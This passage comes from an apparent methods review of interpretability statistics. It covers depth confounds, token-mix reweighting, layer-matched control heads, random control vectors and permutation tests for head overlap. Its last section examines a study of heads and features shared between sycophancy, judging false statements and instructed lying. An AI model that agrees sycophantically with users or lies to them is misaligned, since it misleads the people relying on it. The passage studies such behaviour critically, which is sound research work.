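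The study's best evidence uses one data point per concept, which avoids the depth problem. Across 24 concepts, a concept's peak accuracy across all layers predicted its maximum steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Concepts near zero on both measures inflate these figures, and without them the correlation was 0.50 to 0.52 in two models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three.

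Whether to adjust for depth here depends on how the correlation will be used. Someone who only wants to choose a layer can rely on the raw correlation, because it doesn't matter why late layers work. The relevant comparison is then with a fixed rule, such as always steering at layer 23. That rule might do nearly as well in Gemma-2-2B, where the best layers for the five families all fell between 22 and 24. The adjustment matters for the claim that accuracy at a layer helps predict how well steering works there, beyond what the layer's depth already predicts.

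Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, did use layer indicators. They built steering vectors from 38 datasets at many layers of six models, and defined steerability as the slope of the model's preference for the desired answer against steering strength. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance of positive examples + total variance of negative examples),

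where μ is the steering vector, the average difference between activations on positive and negative examples. They then adjusted for layer and for dataset, one at a time:

| Predictor | Adjusted for dataset | Adjusted for layer |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Intrinsic dimension estimates how many directions the differences between positive and negative examples occupy. Controlling for layer reduced its correlation with steerability from 0.21 to 0.01 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3, so it seems to have tracked depth in that model. In the 4-billion version, the correlation fell only from 0.34 to 0.30.

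The SNR result is stronger, but some of the correlation may arise by construction, because a longer μ raises the SNR and also pushes the model further at the same nominal strength. Length probably doesn't explain all of the correlation, since on the persona datasets the SNR predicted steerability better than its numerator or denominator alone in five of the six models.

The other reservation is that separate adjustments can both miss the same problem. Suppose that some datasets score high on both measures at every layer, and some layers score high on both for every dataset. Adjusting for layer leaves the dataset effect, and adjusting for dataset leaves the layer effect, so the correlation survives both times even if nothing else connects the two measures. Including both sets of indicators removes both effects. With one score for every combination of dataset and layer, the residual is

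score − dataset average − layer average + overall average.

Bhattarai and Alhanai themselves point out that their results are correlations and that an unknown third variable could drive both measures.

The p-values in both studies are probably too small because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream. If, for illustration, each of Billa's adjusted scores correlated at 0.9 with its own value one layer later, the 130 points would carry about as much information as 14 independent ones, and a correlation of 0.507 would have a p-value near 0.08. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), which compares one layer with three others, is stricter. It gives no p-value for the layer's effect, even though 94 of the 96 heads passed a correction for multiple testing, because the unit of analysis for that claim is the layer and the sample had only four.

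### Reweighting the token mix

Layer indicators don't help when comparing two texts. A model may seem to use its early layers more for mathematics than for prose simply because it has to predict different kinds of tokens in each. The 1973 graduate admissions at Berkeley are a well-known example of this kind of problem. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) attributes the overall gap between men's and women's admission rates to the departments they applied to. To adjust for this, we could reweight both groups to the same mix of departments and compare the rates again.

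Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, applied this idea to layers. They compared GSM8K, a set of worked solutions to school mathematics problems, with Wikitext, a set of encyclopedia articles. They perturbed either the first or the last third of a model's layers by moving each layer's output 20% of the way towards its average at that position in the same corpus. The model then had to predict the token three positions past the visible text. The damage D is the resulting fall in accuracy, and the early-late interaction is

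[D_early(GSM8K) − D_early(Wikitext)] − [D_late(GSM8K) − D_late(Wikitext)].

A positive value would normally suggest that early layers are specialized for mathematics. Li and colleagues computed it for all tokens together and for each type of target token, meaning the token that the model has to predict. They used 300 sequences from each corpus:

| Target tokens | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
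|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Whitespace | +0.52 | +0.82 | +0.72 |
| Content words | −0.008 | −0.008 | −0.002 |
| Numbers | −0.018 | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Punctuation | −0.098 | −0.198 | −0.035 |
| Function words | −0.026 | −0.014 | −0.015 |
| All but whitespace | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |

The pooled effect is positive in all three models, but whitespace is the only token class with a positive interaction, and without it the pooled effect is negative in each model. The interaction is negative even for numbers, which one would expect to matter most for mathematics.

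The whitespace effect comes mainly from the late layers. Perturbing them made a single space the model's top prediction at 70% to 91% of positions in GSM8K, whatever the correct token was. Many GSM8K targets are spaces, so accuracy on whitespace rose from about 0.02 to between 0.79 and 0.95. The late damage on GSM8K whitespace is therefore strongly negative, and subtracting it makes the interaction positive. In Wikitext, the perturbed models mostly predicted a comma or "and", and accuracy on whitespace changed much less. The early layers' contribution to the whitespace interaction was negative in every model.

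To reweight, let Δ(τ) be early damage minus late damage for target type τ, and let q(τ) be a share for that type, the same for both corpora. The matched interaction is

M(q) = Σ q(τ) × [Δ_GSM8K(τ) − Δ_Wikitext(τ)].

If π is each corpus's actual share of a type, the pooled interaction equals

M(π_GSM8K) + Σ [π_GSM8K(τ) − π_Wikitext(τ)] × Δ_Wikitext(τ),

apart from a small residual that arises because the study averages accuracy within each sequence first. The second term is the part that comes purely from the difference in mix. For Qwen, the pieces are 0.0207 + 0.0057 − 0.0011 = 0.0253.

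The choice of q can change the sign of the interaction. With GSM8K's mix applied to both corpora, the interaction stays positive in all three models, at +0.021, +0.051 and +0.045, so a researcher who matched the mixes this way would have missed the problem. With Wikitext's mix, it is −0.012, −0.012 and +0.007. The sign differs because a small share of whitespace is enough to determine it. Based on the values in the table, the matched interaction turns positive when whitespace exceeds about 4.6% of targets in Qwen, 3.9% in Llama and 1.8% in Gemma. Whitespace makes up 8% to 10% of targets in GSM8K, which is above all three thresholds, and 2.5% to 2.8% in Wikitext, which is above only Gemma's.

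Reweighting changes only how much each token type counts, so it can't correct a misleading value for one type. Examining the types separately is therefore more informative than any single matched average. Reweighting also requires both corpora to contain enough tokens of each type. When Li and colleagues compared GSM8K with children's stories, only four pairs of sequences had numbers in both sequences, so they left numbers out of the average.

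The size of the whitespace effect depends heavily on the setup. When activations were moved towards those of another sequence instead of the average, the interaction three tokens ahead was close to zero for both whitespace and content words. The result shows that a token mix can produce a false depth effect, but not how often this happens in ordinary next-token studies.

### Why position matching and replication did not help

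Spaces cluster in particular places in GSM8K, such as just before the final answer, so position could plausibly have explained the whitespace effect. Li and colleagues reweighted GSM8K's whitespace targets to match the positions of those in Wikitext, and the interaction was still +0.45, +0.79 and +0.63. It was also positive in every quarter of the text, and for targets at least 17 tokens from the final answer.

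Position matching did not remove the effect because it changes only which spaces are counted. The perturbed model predicts a space almost everywhere in GSM8K, which helps it predict spaces correctly at position 20 just as it does at position 200.

Replication failed to expose the bias for a similar reason. The mix of target tokens depends mainly on the corpora and changes only slightly with the tokenizer, so the imbalance is almost the same for every new model. The effect was concentrated on whitespace in all five instruction-tuned models tested. The pooled effect also appeared in three base models, in both easy and hard problems, and with perturbation size equalized across corpora. None of these replications changed the token mix. Repeating a measurement on more models reduces random error, but it can't expose a bias that all the measurements share. Testing more pairs of corpora would have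 been more informative.

### Screening with the tokenizer

Li and colleagues propose a screen that needs only the tokenizer. It labels a pair of corpora high-risk if all three of these conditions hold:

- whitespace's share of targets is at least 4.5 percentage points higher in the first corpus
- the first corpus has at least 0.5 fewer characters per token
- a standard measure of the difference between the two token mixes, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is at least 0.01

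A pair is low-risk if the whitespace gap is at most 2 points and the gap in characters per token is at most 0.35, in either direction. High-risk pairs should show an interaction concentrated on whitespace, while low-risk pairs should show little concentration and a small pooled effect.

The researchers labelled five more pairs as high or low risk before running any model on them. They then ran three models on each pair, and all 15 results fell in the predicted region. Removing whitespace reversed the sign in all 14 high- and medium-risk cases with a positive pooled effect, and in two of the ten other positive cases.

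These results are encouraging but narrower than the counts suggest. The researchers chose the cutoffs for a successful prediction after seeing the calibration results, so they call the test exploratory. Every high-risk pair has GSM8K as its first corpus, so the high-risk label is untested on other kinds of text. The 11 calibration results come from only three pairs of corpora.

The screen is known to be weak on code. Across the calibration results, the whitespace gap correlated at only 0.09 with the concentration of the effect on whitespace, but at 0.96 without the code pair. About 95% of the whitespace targets in code are line breaks and indentation, which carry structure, while those in GSM8K are plain spaces. The screen therefore treats code as a boundary case and makes no prediction for it.

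The screen also can't detect differences that appear only when the model runs. Under the milder perturbation, with ordinary next-token prediction, content words had a small positive interaction of +0.009 to +0.015 in five models. Before perturbation, the models correctly predicted 61% to 88% of content words in GSM8K but only 31% to 43% in Wikitext. The perturbation mostly destroys correct predictions, and more of them in early layers than in late ones, so the corpus with more correct predictions shows a larger gap between early and late damage. When Li and colleagues separated correctly predicted words from the others and reweighted both corpora to Wikitext's proportions of the two groups, every interval for the interaction included zero.

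That adjustment may remove too much, because whether the model predicts a word correctly depends on the same layers the study perturbs. Correctness could therefore be part of the mechanism. Grouping words only by features of the input, such as whether the word had already appeared in the text, left a smaller positive effect, and its interval excluded zero in four of the five models.

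## Control heads and control vectors matched on layer, norm and position

Regression estimates how much of a component's score comes from its layer. A matched control measures this directly by applying the same intervention to other components from the same layers. If removing five chosen heads does more damage than removing five others from the same layers, the layers alone don't explain the damage. If the damage is about equal, there is no evidence that the chosen heads matter more than the others. Similarly, when a replacement activation changes the output, a control vector with random direction and the same norm shows how much of the change any disruption would cause.

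### Drawing heads from the same layers

A layer-matched test of a set of candidate heads has five steps:

1. Count the candidates in each layer.
2. From each layer, draw that many heads at random, without replacement, from the heads that are not candidates.
3. Combine these heads into one control set and score it on the same data as the candidates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. Count the control sets that match or exceed the candidates' score, and convert the count to a p-value with the permutation-test formula given earlier.

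Drawing control heads without replacement prevents one head from being matched to several candidates. The candidates also need to be selected on different data from that used in step 3, because heads chosen for their high scores on one sample probably scored high partly by luck, and the control heads were not chosen for high scores.

### The GPT-2 small study

Huang used this procedure in the ablation study described earlier. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. Huang generated 200 copying prompts, used half of them to find the five heads whose removal most reduced the log-probability of the correct word, and scored those heads on the other half. Three of the five were in layer 0, one was in layer 1 and one in layer 11. Huang compared them with 1,000 layer-matched sets and 1,000 sets drawn from the whole model:

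| Heads removed | Average loss of log-probability (nats) | 5th to 95th percentile of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Five candidates | 0.412 | |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Layer-matched heads | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

A loss of 0.412 nats means the correct word's probability falls by about a third. No layer-matched set reached that value, so p is about 0.001, as it was for the random sets.

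Matching on layer raises the null average from 0.029 to 0.051 because the heads in layers 0, 1 and 11 matter more for this task than the average head. These figures understate the rise, since Huang's random draws could include the five candidates while the layer-matched draws could not. The random average is close to the average over all 144 heads, and the candidates contribute about 0.014 of it (5 × 0.412/144). The other 139 heads therefore average only about 0.015, less than a third of the layer-matched average. Even so, the layers account for only about 9% of the gap between the candidates and those other heads.

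The same arithmetic applies to Huang's replication on DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads. The random average (0.080) is higher than the layer-matched one (0.054) only because it includes the five candidates, which average 0.586 and contribute about half of the random figure. Without them, the remaining heads average about 0.042, so layer matching raises the null in this model too.

Beating a matched control still doesn't show that the heads are specialized for copying. To test that, Huang also removed each head while the model did simple additions, and subtracted the loss on addition from the loss on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the candidates and 0.011 on average for random sets, but 77 of the 1,000 random sets had a difference at least as large as the candidates', giving p = 0.078. Huang had committed in advance to reporting one larger run, with 500 prompts per task.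 In that run the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274.

The first run's results imply that removing the candidates worsened performance on addition by 0.273 nats, about two-thirds as much as on copying. This is plausible for heads in layer 0, since every later layer depends on their output. Layer matching can't rule out this kind of general damage, because a head that is unusually important within its layer can also be important for every task. Huang reports the specificity test only against unrestricted random sets, so it is unclear how other heads from the same layers would have done. In DistilGPT2, the candidates did pass the test (0.492 nats, p = 0.001).

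Matched controls also offer little protection against a faulty intervention. In both models, the faulty ablation code described earlier selected five heads, none of which the correct code selected. Those heads would probably also have beaten a matched control, since the control scores would have come from the same faulty code. Huang guards against this by testing directly that the correct code zeroes the intended head's values just before the output matrix and changes nothing else there.

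### How many draws are enough

Some studies use a single control. In the robotic task mentioned earlier, Bektursun found that removing one copying head from layer 26 cut the success rate from 63.3% to 10.0%, while removing a control head from the same layer cut it to 46.7%. The first drop is 3.2 times the second. But Bektursun chose the control for its low copying score, and the copying head ranked fourth in a sweep of all 32 heads in the layer, which gives a p-value of 4/32 = 0.125.

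Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, show how unreliable a single draw can be. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, and found heads that attend to the relevant part of an image. Varying the question, the images and the tokens whose attention they measured gave them 12 sets of 100 heads. They put each set through two tests:

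- The steering test forces the heads' attention onto one of four pictures in a grid. The score is the probability of the correct answer when the heads attend to the correct picture, minus its probability when they attend to a wrong one.
- The necessity test stops the heads from attending to the image at all. The score is essentially the resulting fall in the probability of the correct answer.

On the steering test, individual layer-matched sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, and none of the 12 discovered sets did significantly better than its controls (p ≥ 0.14). A researcher with one control set could have reached almost any conclusion. On the necessity test, the controls were tightly clustered around zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.007. The two strongest discovered sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, more than 17 standard deviations above them. A single draw would have given the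 right answer there, but one can't know that without making several. (The steering result applies to the very strong intervention that earlier work had used. A pilot with a weaker one suggested that several discovered sets do separate from random ones.)

The number of draws also limits how small the p-value can be. With 20 draws, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, which is too large to remain significant after correction for 12 tests. The strictest step of the Holm correction, which Kadir and Sonntag used, requires p ≤ 0.05/12 and hence at least 239 draws. They used 250 draws for the two strongest sets, which gave a corrected p of 0.048.

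A single random draw is more informative when it does as well as the chosen heads, because one example is enough to prove that another set can match them. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) removed heads to make image models harder to fool with misleading text in a picture. In one experiment, a random set from the same layers came within five correct answers out of 3,166 of the selected heads on the easy and medium questions. The selected heads did better only on the hard questions, by 28 answers. The paper therefore does not claim that its selection is better in that setting.

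### Induction heads and function-vector heads

An earlier and more influential use of layer-matched heads comes from research on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by how strongly they attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. They then replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads in each layer.

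On one task, Llama-3-8B had to recognize letter sequences such as "X H X H" from ten examples:

| Heads removed | Fall in accuracy, top-ranked heads | Fall in accuracy, layer-matched random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.6 points | 5.4 points |
| 3% | 39.8 points | 11.6 points |

The full model's accuracy was 91.3%. Crosbie and Shutova used three random draws, so no single comparison can give a p-value below 0.25. However, they found a gap in this direction on nearly all their tasks in both models.

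*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) argues that such results give induction heads too much credit. It compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate, in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The two groups overlap little, but in most models the top induction heads are around the 90th to 95th percentile for function-vector score. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, this hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt accuracy substantially.

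Yin and Steinhardt's main random baseline ignores layers, but they also ran random ablations one layer at a time. To remove A heads at a given layer, they drew all A from that layer if it had enough. Otherwise they removed the whole layer and drew the rest from elsewhere. This shows how much damage random removal does at each depth, but it doesn't provide a control matched to the candidates' layers. It is most useful for small A. In a model with 32 layers, each layer holds about 3% of the heads, and they removed up to 20%. At 20%, the "random heads" are an entire layer plus heads from all over the model.

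The two studies disagree mainly because a random head from the same layer matches an induction head on depth but not on function-vector score, a mismatch that matching on layer couldn't have revealed. The studies also used different models and tasks, so the disagreement isn't fully settled. Crosbie and Shutova also blocked only the induction attention pattern in the top 1% of heads, which lowered Llama-3-8B's performance on the letter task by 26.0 points, nearly as much as removing those heads entirely. This is evidence that induction itself matters, although the block also hides the examples' labels, which a function-vector head might need too.

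### Random vectors with the original norm

Activation patching needs controls for a similar reason. Replacing an activation adds new information, but it also destroys the old, and either could change the output. A common control replaces the activation x with a random vector of the same length,

x′ = ‖x‖ × g/‖g‖,

where each entry of g is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The length has to be set separately for each layer because activation norms grow with depth. In a model with 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity between x′ and x is typically only about 0.04, so almost nothing of the original remains.

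Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used this control on unfinished sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to the store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", but early in training the Pythia models tend to prefer "John", the repeated name. The score is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. In the 160-million-parameter model, they replaced the residual stream at one token in layers 3 to 5, either with the stream from a similar sentence that had a different name there or with a random vector of the same norm:

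| Token | Replacement | Change in score, early in training | Change in score, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | From another sentence | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Second "John" | Random | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| First "John" | Random | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| "Mary" | Random | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Token after first "John" | Random | −0.815 | −4.450 |

At the second "John", the two replacements had almost the same effect. Dahiya and Blondin conclude that the effect comes from disrupting the activation, not from importing another name. Without the random control, the +0.953 could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the imported name caused the effect.

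The other rows act as position controls. Random replacement had large effects at every tested token, and early in training it improved the score more at the first "John" than at the second. The size of the effect therefore doesn't distinguish the second "John" from the other tokens, but the change of sign during training does, because it occurs only there.

Random vectors have the right length but an unnatural direction. Later layers were never trained on such inputs, so a random vector may do more damage than any real activation would. In this experiment, the activation from another sentence serves as a check because it is a natural input, and it had the same effect as the random vector.

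Controls for single directions can match the original more closely. In the same model, Dahiya and Blondin trained a probe to find a direction that distinguishes repeated names from new ones, then subtracted increasing multiples of it early in training. The model's accuracy in choosing between the two names fell from 0.317 to 0.230. Subtracting random directions of the same length had almost no effect, nor did subtracting a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels. The shuffled-label direction is the stricter control because it comes from the same activations and fitting procedure. The decoded direction therefore affects accuracy, but it can't be the cause of the early errors, because subtracting it made the model worse.

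### Donors from the same position

A control can also use a real activation from unrelated text. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied how models complete rhyming couplets. They replaced the activation at the last word of the first line with one from a line ending in a different rhyme, and counted how often the model's second line switched to the new rhyme. At the best layer, it switched 96% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and 90% in Qwen3-32B.

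The controls were a vector of zeros and a donor activation from the same token position in a sentence about the weather. With either control, the new rhyme almost never appeared at any layer. Matching position matters because activations carry information about position, which a donor from elsewhere would change along with the content. The donor also has a norm and direction that occur naturally in the model. However, the match covers only the token's index, so the donor token may be in the middle of its sentence while the original ends a line of verse.

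The control in this study was easier to beat than Dahiya and Blondin's because this study counted rhymes, while theirs measured the difference between two logits. Damaging an activation rarely makes a model produce one particular rhyme, so the rhyme count was already fairly specific. A logit difference moves towards zero when the model loses the information that separates the two logits. Dahiya and Blondin's random replacement at the second "John" moved the score from −0.753 to +0.167 early in training, and from +3.790 to −0.336 in the finished model.

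### Running out of heads

Layer matching fails when too many of a layer's heads are candidates. *Thought Anchors* (2025) removed up to 512 heads with sharply peaked attention from a reasoning model and compared them with other heads from the same layers. In some late layers, more than half the heads were candidates, so there weren't enough others to draw from. The paper instead used the heads with the least peaked attention as the control, which is no longer a random draw and can include candidates. If 60% of a layer's heads are candidates, the control is the bottom 60%, and the two groups share 20% of the layer's heads. A third of the control heads in that layer are then candidates themselves.

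Matching on layer causes problems well before a layer runs out of control heads. Suppose a layer has six heads, three of which are candidates, and all the scores are noise. The other three heads are the only possible control set, so all B draws are identical. The candidates beat this set half the time, and whenever they do, the test reports its smallest possible p-value despite there being no effect.

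More generally, if k of a layer's H heads are candidates and they don't differ systematically from the rest, the candidates' average still varies more around the average of the remaining heads than the control sets' averages do. The ratio of the variances is H/(H − 2k), which is 2 for three candidates among 12 heads, as in layer 0 of Huang's study. The difference hardly matters there because Huang's candidates are roughly twelve standard deviations above the controls, but it could easily make a borderline result look significant. Letting the draws include the candidates removes the bias but loses some power, and turns the procedure into a within-layer permutation test.

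### Matching on several properties

Candidate heads usually differ from other heads in more than layer. Pandey, for example, matches random heads on the norm of their output weights (see the next section). Matching on more properties makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer heads to choose from.

Kadir and Sonntag divided heads into five groups by attention to the image and drew each control head from the same layer and group as the head it replaced. A layer has 32 heads, so each group has only about six per layer on average. When a group ran out, they used the nearest group in the same layer. Their discovered heads attend to images far more than most heads do, so some of the controls were probably poor matches. All the significant necessity results remained significant under this stricter matching. On the steering test, four sets that had not beaten their layer-matched controls beat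 all 20 of the new ones, although the new controls varied as widely as the old ones.

Dahiya and Blondin matched on six properties within each layer, including output norm, attention to each name, and how strongly the head writes the repeated name. Their candidates were heads that seemed to push the early model towards that name. For each candidate, they ranked the other heads in its layer by similarity, and from these they built 200 control sets. They then replaced each set's outputs with averages and measured the improvement in the score:

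| Model | Candidates | Highest of 200 matched sets |
|---|---|---|
| Released 160M model | +1.092 | +0.056 |
| Separately trained 160M model | +0.319 | +0.316 |

The candidates stand out clearly from the controls in the first model but only barely in the second. On a stricter score that includes a third name, the best control in the second model did slightly better than the candidates (+0.250 against +0.240).

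Close matches on six properties are hard to find in models this small. The released model has 12 heads per layer, and two of its layers contain four candidates each, leaving only eight possible controls in each of those layers. Splitting each property into just high and low already gives 64 combinations. The matched heads may therefore be quite different from the candidates, which makes the wide gap in the first model less conclusive than it looks.

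Controls can also be matched too closely. A head copies names by attending to a name and writing it, so a control that matched perfectly on both would be another copying head. Matching this closely removes part of the effect under study, as adjusting for a mediator does in a regression. The narrow gap in the second model could mean that the candidates aren't special, or that some of the controls also copy names.

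### Redundant heads

Matched controls can miss a real function if several heads share it. Ma and Rui found that in Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. When they patched single heads at the line break, no head had a measurable effect, so testing one head at a time against others from its layer would have found nothing. Patching the three heads that attend most to the rhyming word also had almost no effect, but patching the top five switched the rhyme 46% of the time. Replacing the entire residual stream at the best layer switched it 63% of the time.

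Huang scores both the candidate heads and the controls by averaging single-head effects, so the study never removes five heads together. Once all 144 effects are known, 1,000 control draws need no further runs of the model. But if two heads can replace each other, removing either one alone does little damage, and both get low scores. Testing sets jointly would require a new ablation run for every draw.

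Joint tests can still miss an effect if the sets of heads are too small. Kadir and Sonntag's strongest sets scored 0.015 to 0.045 on the necessity test with 20 to 60 heads, and 0.09 to 0.20 with 100 to 160. When they drew random subsets of 9 to 29 heads from groups that had a clear effect as a whole, the average effect was about zero.

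## Permutation tests for head and neuron scores

A permutation test usually requires no further runs of the model, because the researcher only shuffles scores or activations that already exist. What its p-value means depends on what the researcher shuffles:

| Shuffled items | Held fixed | Destroyed | Claim under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component labels across the model | All the scores on each metric | Every link between the two metrics, including a shared trend with depth | The two metrics are related in some way |
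| Component labels within each layer | Each layer's scores on each metric | The link between the metrics among components of one layer | The same components score high on both metrics, not just the same layers |
| Example labels | Every activation, and the number of examples with each label | The link between activations and labels | The activations differ between the labelled groups |
| Attention weights within a row | All the weights in the row, and so its entropy | Which token receives which weight | The head favours the target tokens over other tokens in the text |

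Any property of the data that a shuffle destroys can produce a low p-value, but a property that the shuffle preserves can't do so by itself, because it is also present in the null.

### Overlap between two lists of top heads

Suppose a model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and two metrics each yield a list of the top 12 heads. Both lists contain six heads from layer 8 and six from layer 9, and the lists share six heads.

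If we shuffle labels across the whole model, the overlap X follows a hypergeometric distribution. For N heads and two lists of length K,

P(X = x) = C(K, x) × C(N − K, K − x) / C(N, K),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The expected overlap is K²/N, which is 144/144 = 1. An overlap of six or more has a probability of about 0.00006, so the result looks overwhelming.

If we shuffle only within layers, each layer has its own distribution. For a layer with H heads, of which a are on the first list and b on the second,

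P(X = x) = C(a, x) × C(H − a, b − x) / C(H, b).

The expected overlap in each layer is ab/H, and the expected total is the sum over layers. Layers 8 and 9 each contribute 6 × 6/12 = 3, so the expected total is 6, the same as the observed overlap. The probability of an overlap of six or more is now 0.65, and the lists would have to share nine heads for p to fall below 0.05.

The whole-model test supports the claim that both metrics pick out layers 8 and 9, but it can't show that they pick out the same heads. The within-layer test can't detect agreement between the lists when they fill whole layers. If both lists consisted of all 12 heads in layer 8, every shuffle would give an overlap of 12, and p would be 1.

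Gemma-3-27B is close to this example. Pandey found that its first-layer heads write vectors about 100 times as long as those from heads elsewhere. The top-15 lists for sycophancy and for judging false statements share eight heads. Shuffling across all 1,984 heads in the model gives an expected overlap of 0.11 and p below 10⁻¹⁴. But if all the heads on both lists are among the 32 in the first layer, as their norms suggest, shuffling within that layer gives an expected overlap of 7.0 and p = 0.37. The top heads also write in almost unrelated directions in the two tasks (average cosine 0.06), and Pandey leaves the model out of the head-level analysis.

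### An early case from pruning

Pruning researchers, who remove weights from a network to reduce the computation needed to run it, used a within-layer shuffle several years earlier. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tested four methods that prune image classifiers before training. Each method scores every weight and removes those that look least useful. One method, SNIP, multiplies each weight by the gradient of the loss and removes the weights with the smallest products.

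A permutation test examined whether the pruning scores identified particular weights by shuffling the positions of the removed weights within each layer before training the network. Accuracy stayed the same or improved with all four pruning methods, so the only useful information in the scores was how many weights to remove from each layer.

Those per-layer proportions are still useful. In VGG-16, SNIP could remove 59% of the weights without losing accuracy, compared with 20% for random pruning, which removes about the same share from every layer. Removing the smallest weights after training worked up to 93.1%, and in that case the shuffle reduced accuracy, so the method's choice of individual weights matters.

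Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, found that shuffling the pruning mask barely changes the distribution of the surviving weights. Before training, weights differ only in their random starting values, so a network with a shuffled mask starts from nearly the same statistical state. Trained heads differ in more ways, but a head's score can still reflect only the layer it is in. The layer-matched draws in the previous section check for this in ablation.

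### The sycophancy and lying study

Pandey argues that the same heads register a false statement whether the model is judging it in isolation or a user is pressing the model to agree. The evidence starts with write norms, computed from 200 pairs of prompts per task. The two tasks use different questions, so shared content can't explain an overlap. Pandey sets the list length at √N, rounded up, which makes the expected overlap about one head in a model of any size. Eight models went through a within-layer permutation test:

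| Model | Heads | List length | Shared heads | Share of list | Ratio to whole-model chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 | 87% | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 19 | 11 | 58% | 10.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 672 | 26 | 16 | 62% | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 34 | 25 | 74% | 24.9 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1,472 | 39 | 26 | 67% | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5,120 | 72 | 48 | 67% | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 | 79% | 56.3 |
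| Llama-3.3-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 51 | 71% | 50.4 |

All eight models had p below 10⁻⁴, the smallest value 10,000 shuffles can give. The layers alone therefore don't explain the overlap in these models. Pandey stopped at eight because of the computation required, but shuffling existing scores takes very little. The five untested models include Phi-4, which has the lowest share (16 of 40 heads).

The ratios in the last column are harder to interpret. The highest possible ratio is N/K, or about √N, so the ratio rises with model size even if the share of common heads stays the same. Gemma-2-2B has the highest share but the second-lowest ratio. The ratios also use the whole-model expectation, and Pandey doesn't report the average overlap under the within-layer shuffle, which could be much higher. Gemma-2-2B has eight heads per layer, and if both lists took four heads from each of three layers and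 three from a fourth, the expected overlap would be 7.1. An overlap of 13 would still have a p-value of about 0.0001, but it would be 1.8 times chance instead of 12 times.

The within-layer test also doesn't show why the same heads score high. Some heads may write strongly under any contrast between prompts, which would put them near the top of their layer for sycophancy, false statements and almost anything else. The shuffle would destroy this general pattern as well as a specific one, so the test can't distinguish between them.

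Pandey's write-norm-matched control deals with part of this problem. It ablates random heads whose output weight matrices have the same norms as those of the shared heads, and compares the changes in the logit difference between the model's two possible answers. The shared heads had the larger effect in all six models tested. In Llama-3.3-70B the change was +4.60 for the shared heads and +0.17 for the random heads, but in Mistral-7B the changes were only +0.45 and +0.31. Despite its name, the control matches only the norms of the output weights, while a head's write norm also depends on how much the vector entering those weights differs between conditions. The control therefore makes large weights an unlikely explanation, but a head that reacts to any change in the prompt could still pass the test. A stricter control would use heads with equally high write norms under an unrelated contrast.

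In Gemma-2-2B, the sycophancy list still shared 13 of 15 heads when Pandey replaced the false-statement task with question answering that required a judgement of correctness. When the task did not require that judgement, the overlap fell to 5 of 15. Five shared heads still have a whole-model p-value of about 0.002 under the hypergeometric formula, so a contrast unrelated to correctness passes that test. The evidence for a specific function is the drop from 13 to 5 shared heads, not the low p-value of either overlap.

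Unrelated control contrasts, of sentiment and topic, gave overlaps of 4 to 7 times chance. Pandey's third task, in which the prompt instructs the model to lie, does no better than these controls in two models. Its list shares 6 of 15 heads with the sycophancy list in Gemma-2-2B (5.5 times chance) and 7 of 26 in Gemma-2-9B (7.0 times). In Qwen3-8B, the overlap is 25 of 34.

A similar control for SAE features gave a less clear separation. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 41 of the top 100 features for sycophancy were also in the top 100 for false statements, and 24 were in the top 100 for the sentiment of film reviews. Pandey concludes that the shared features respond to evaluation in general, with an emphasis on factual correctness. Depth can't explain the overlap, because all the features come from one layer. But the reported ratios of 269 and 157 times chance were calculated as if any of the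 65,536 features could make the list, and most SAE features are inactive on a given token. If only 500 were ever active at the end of these prompts, the expected overlap would be 20 features instead of 0.15, and 24 would be unremarkable. Shuffling only among features of similar density would correct for this.

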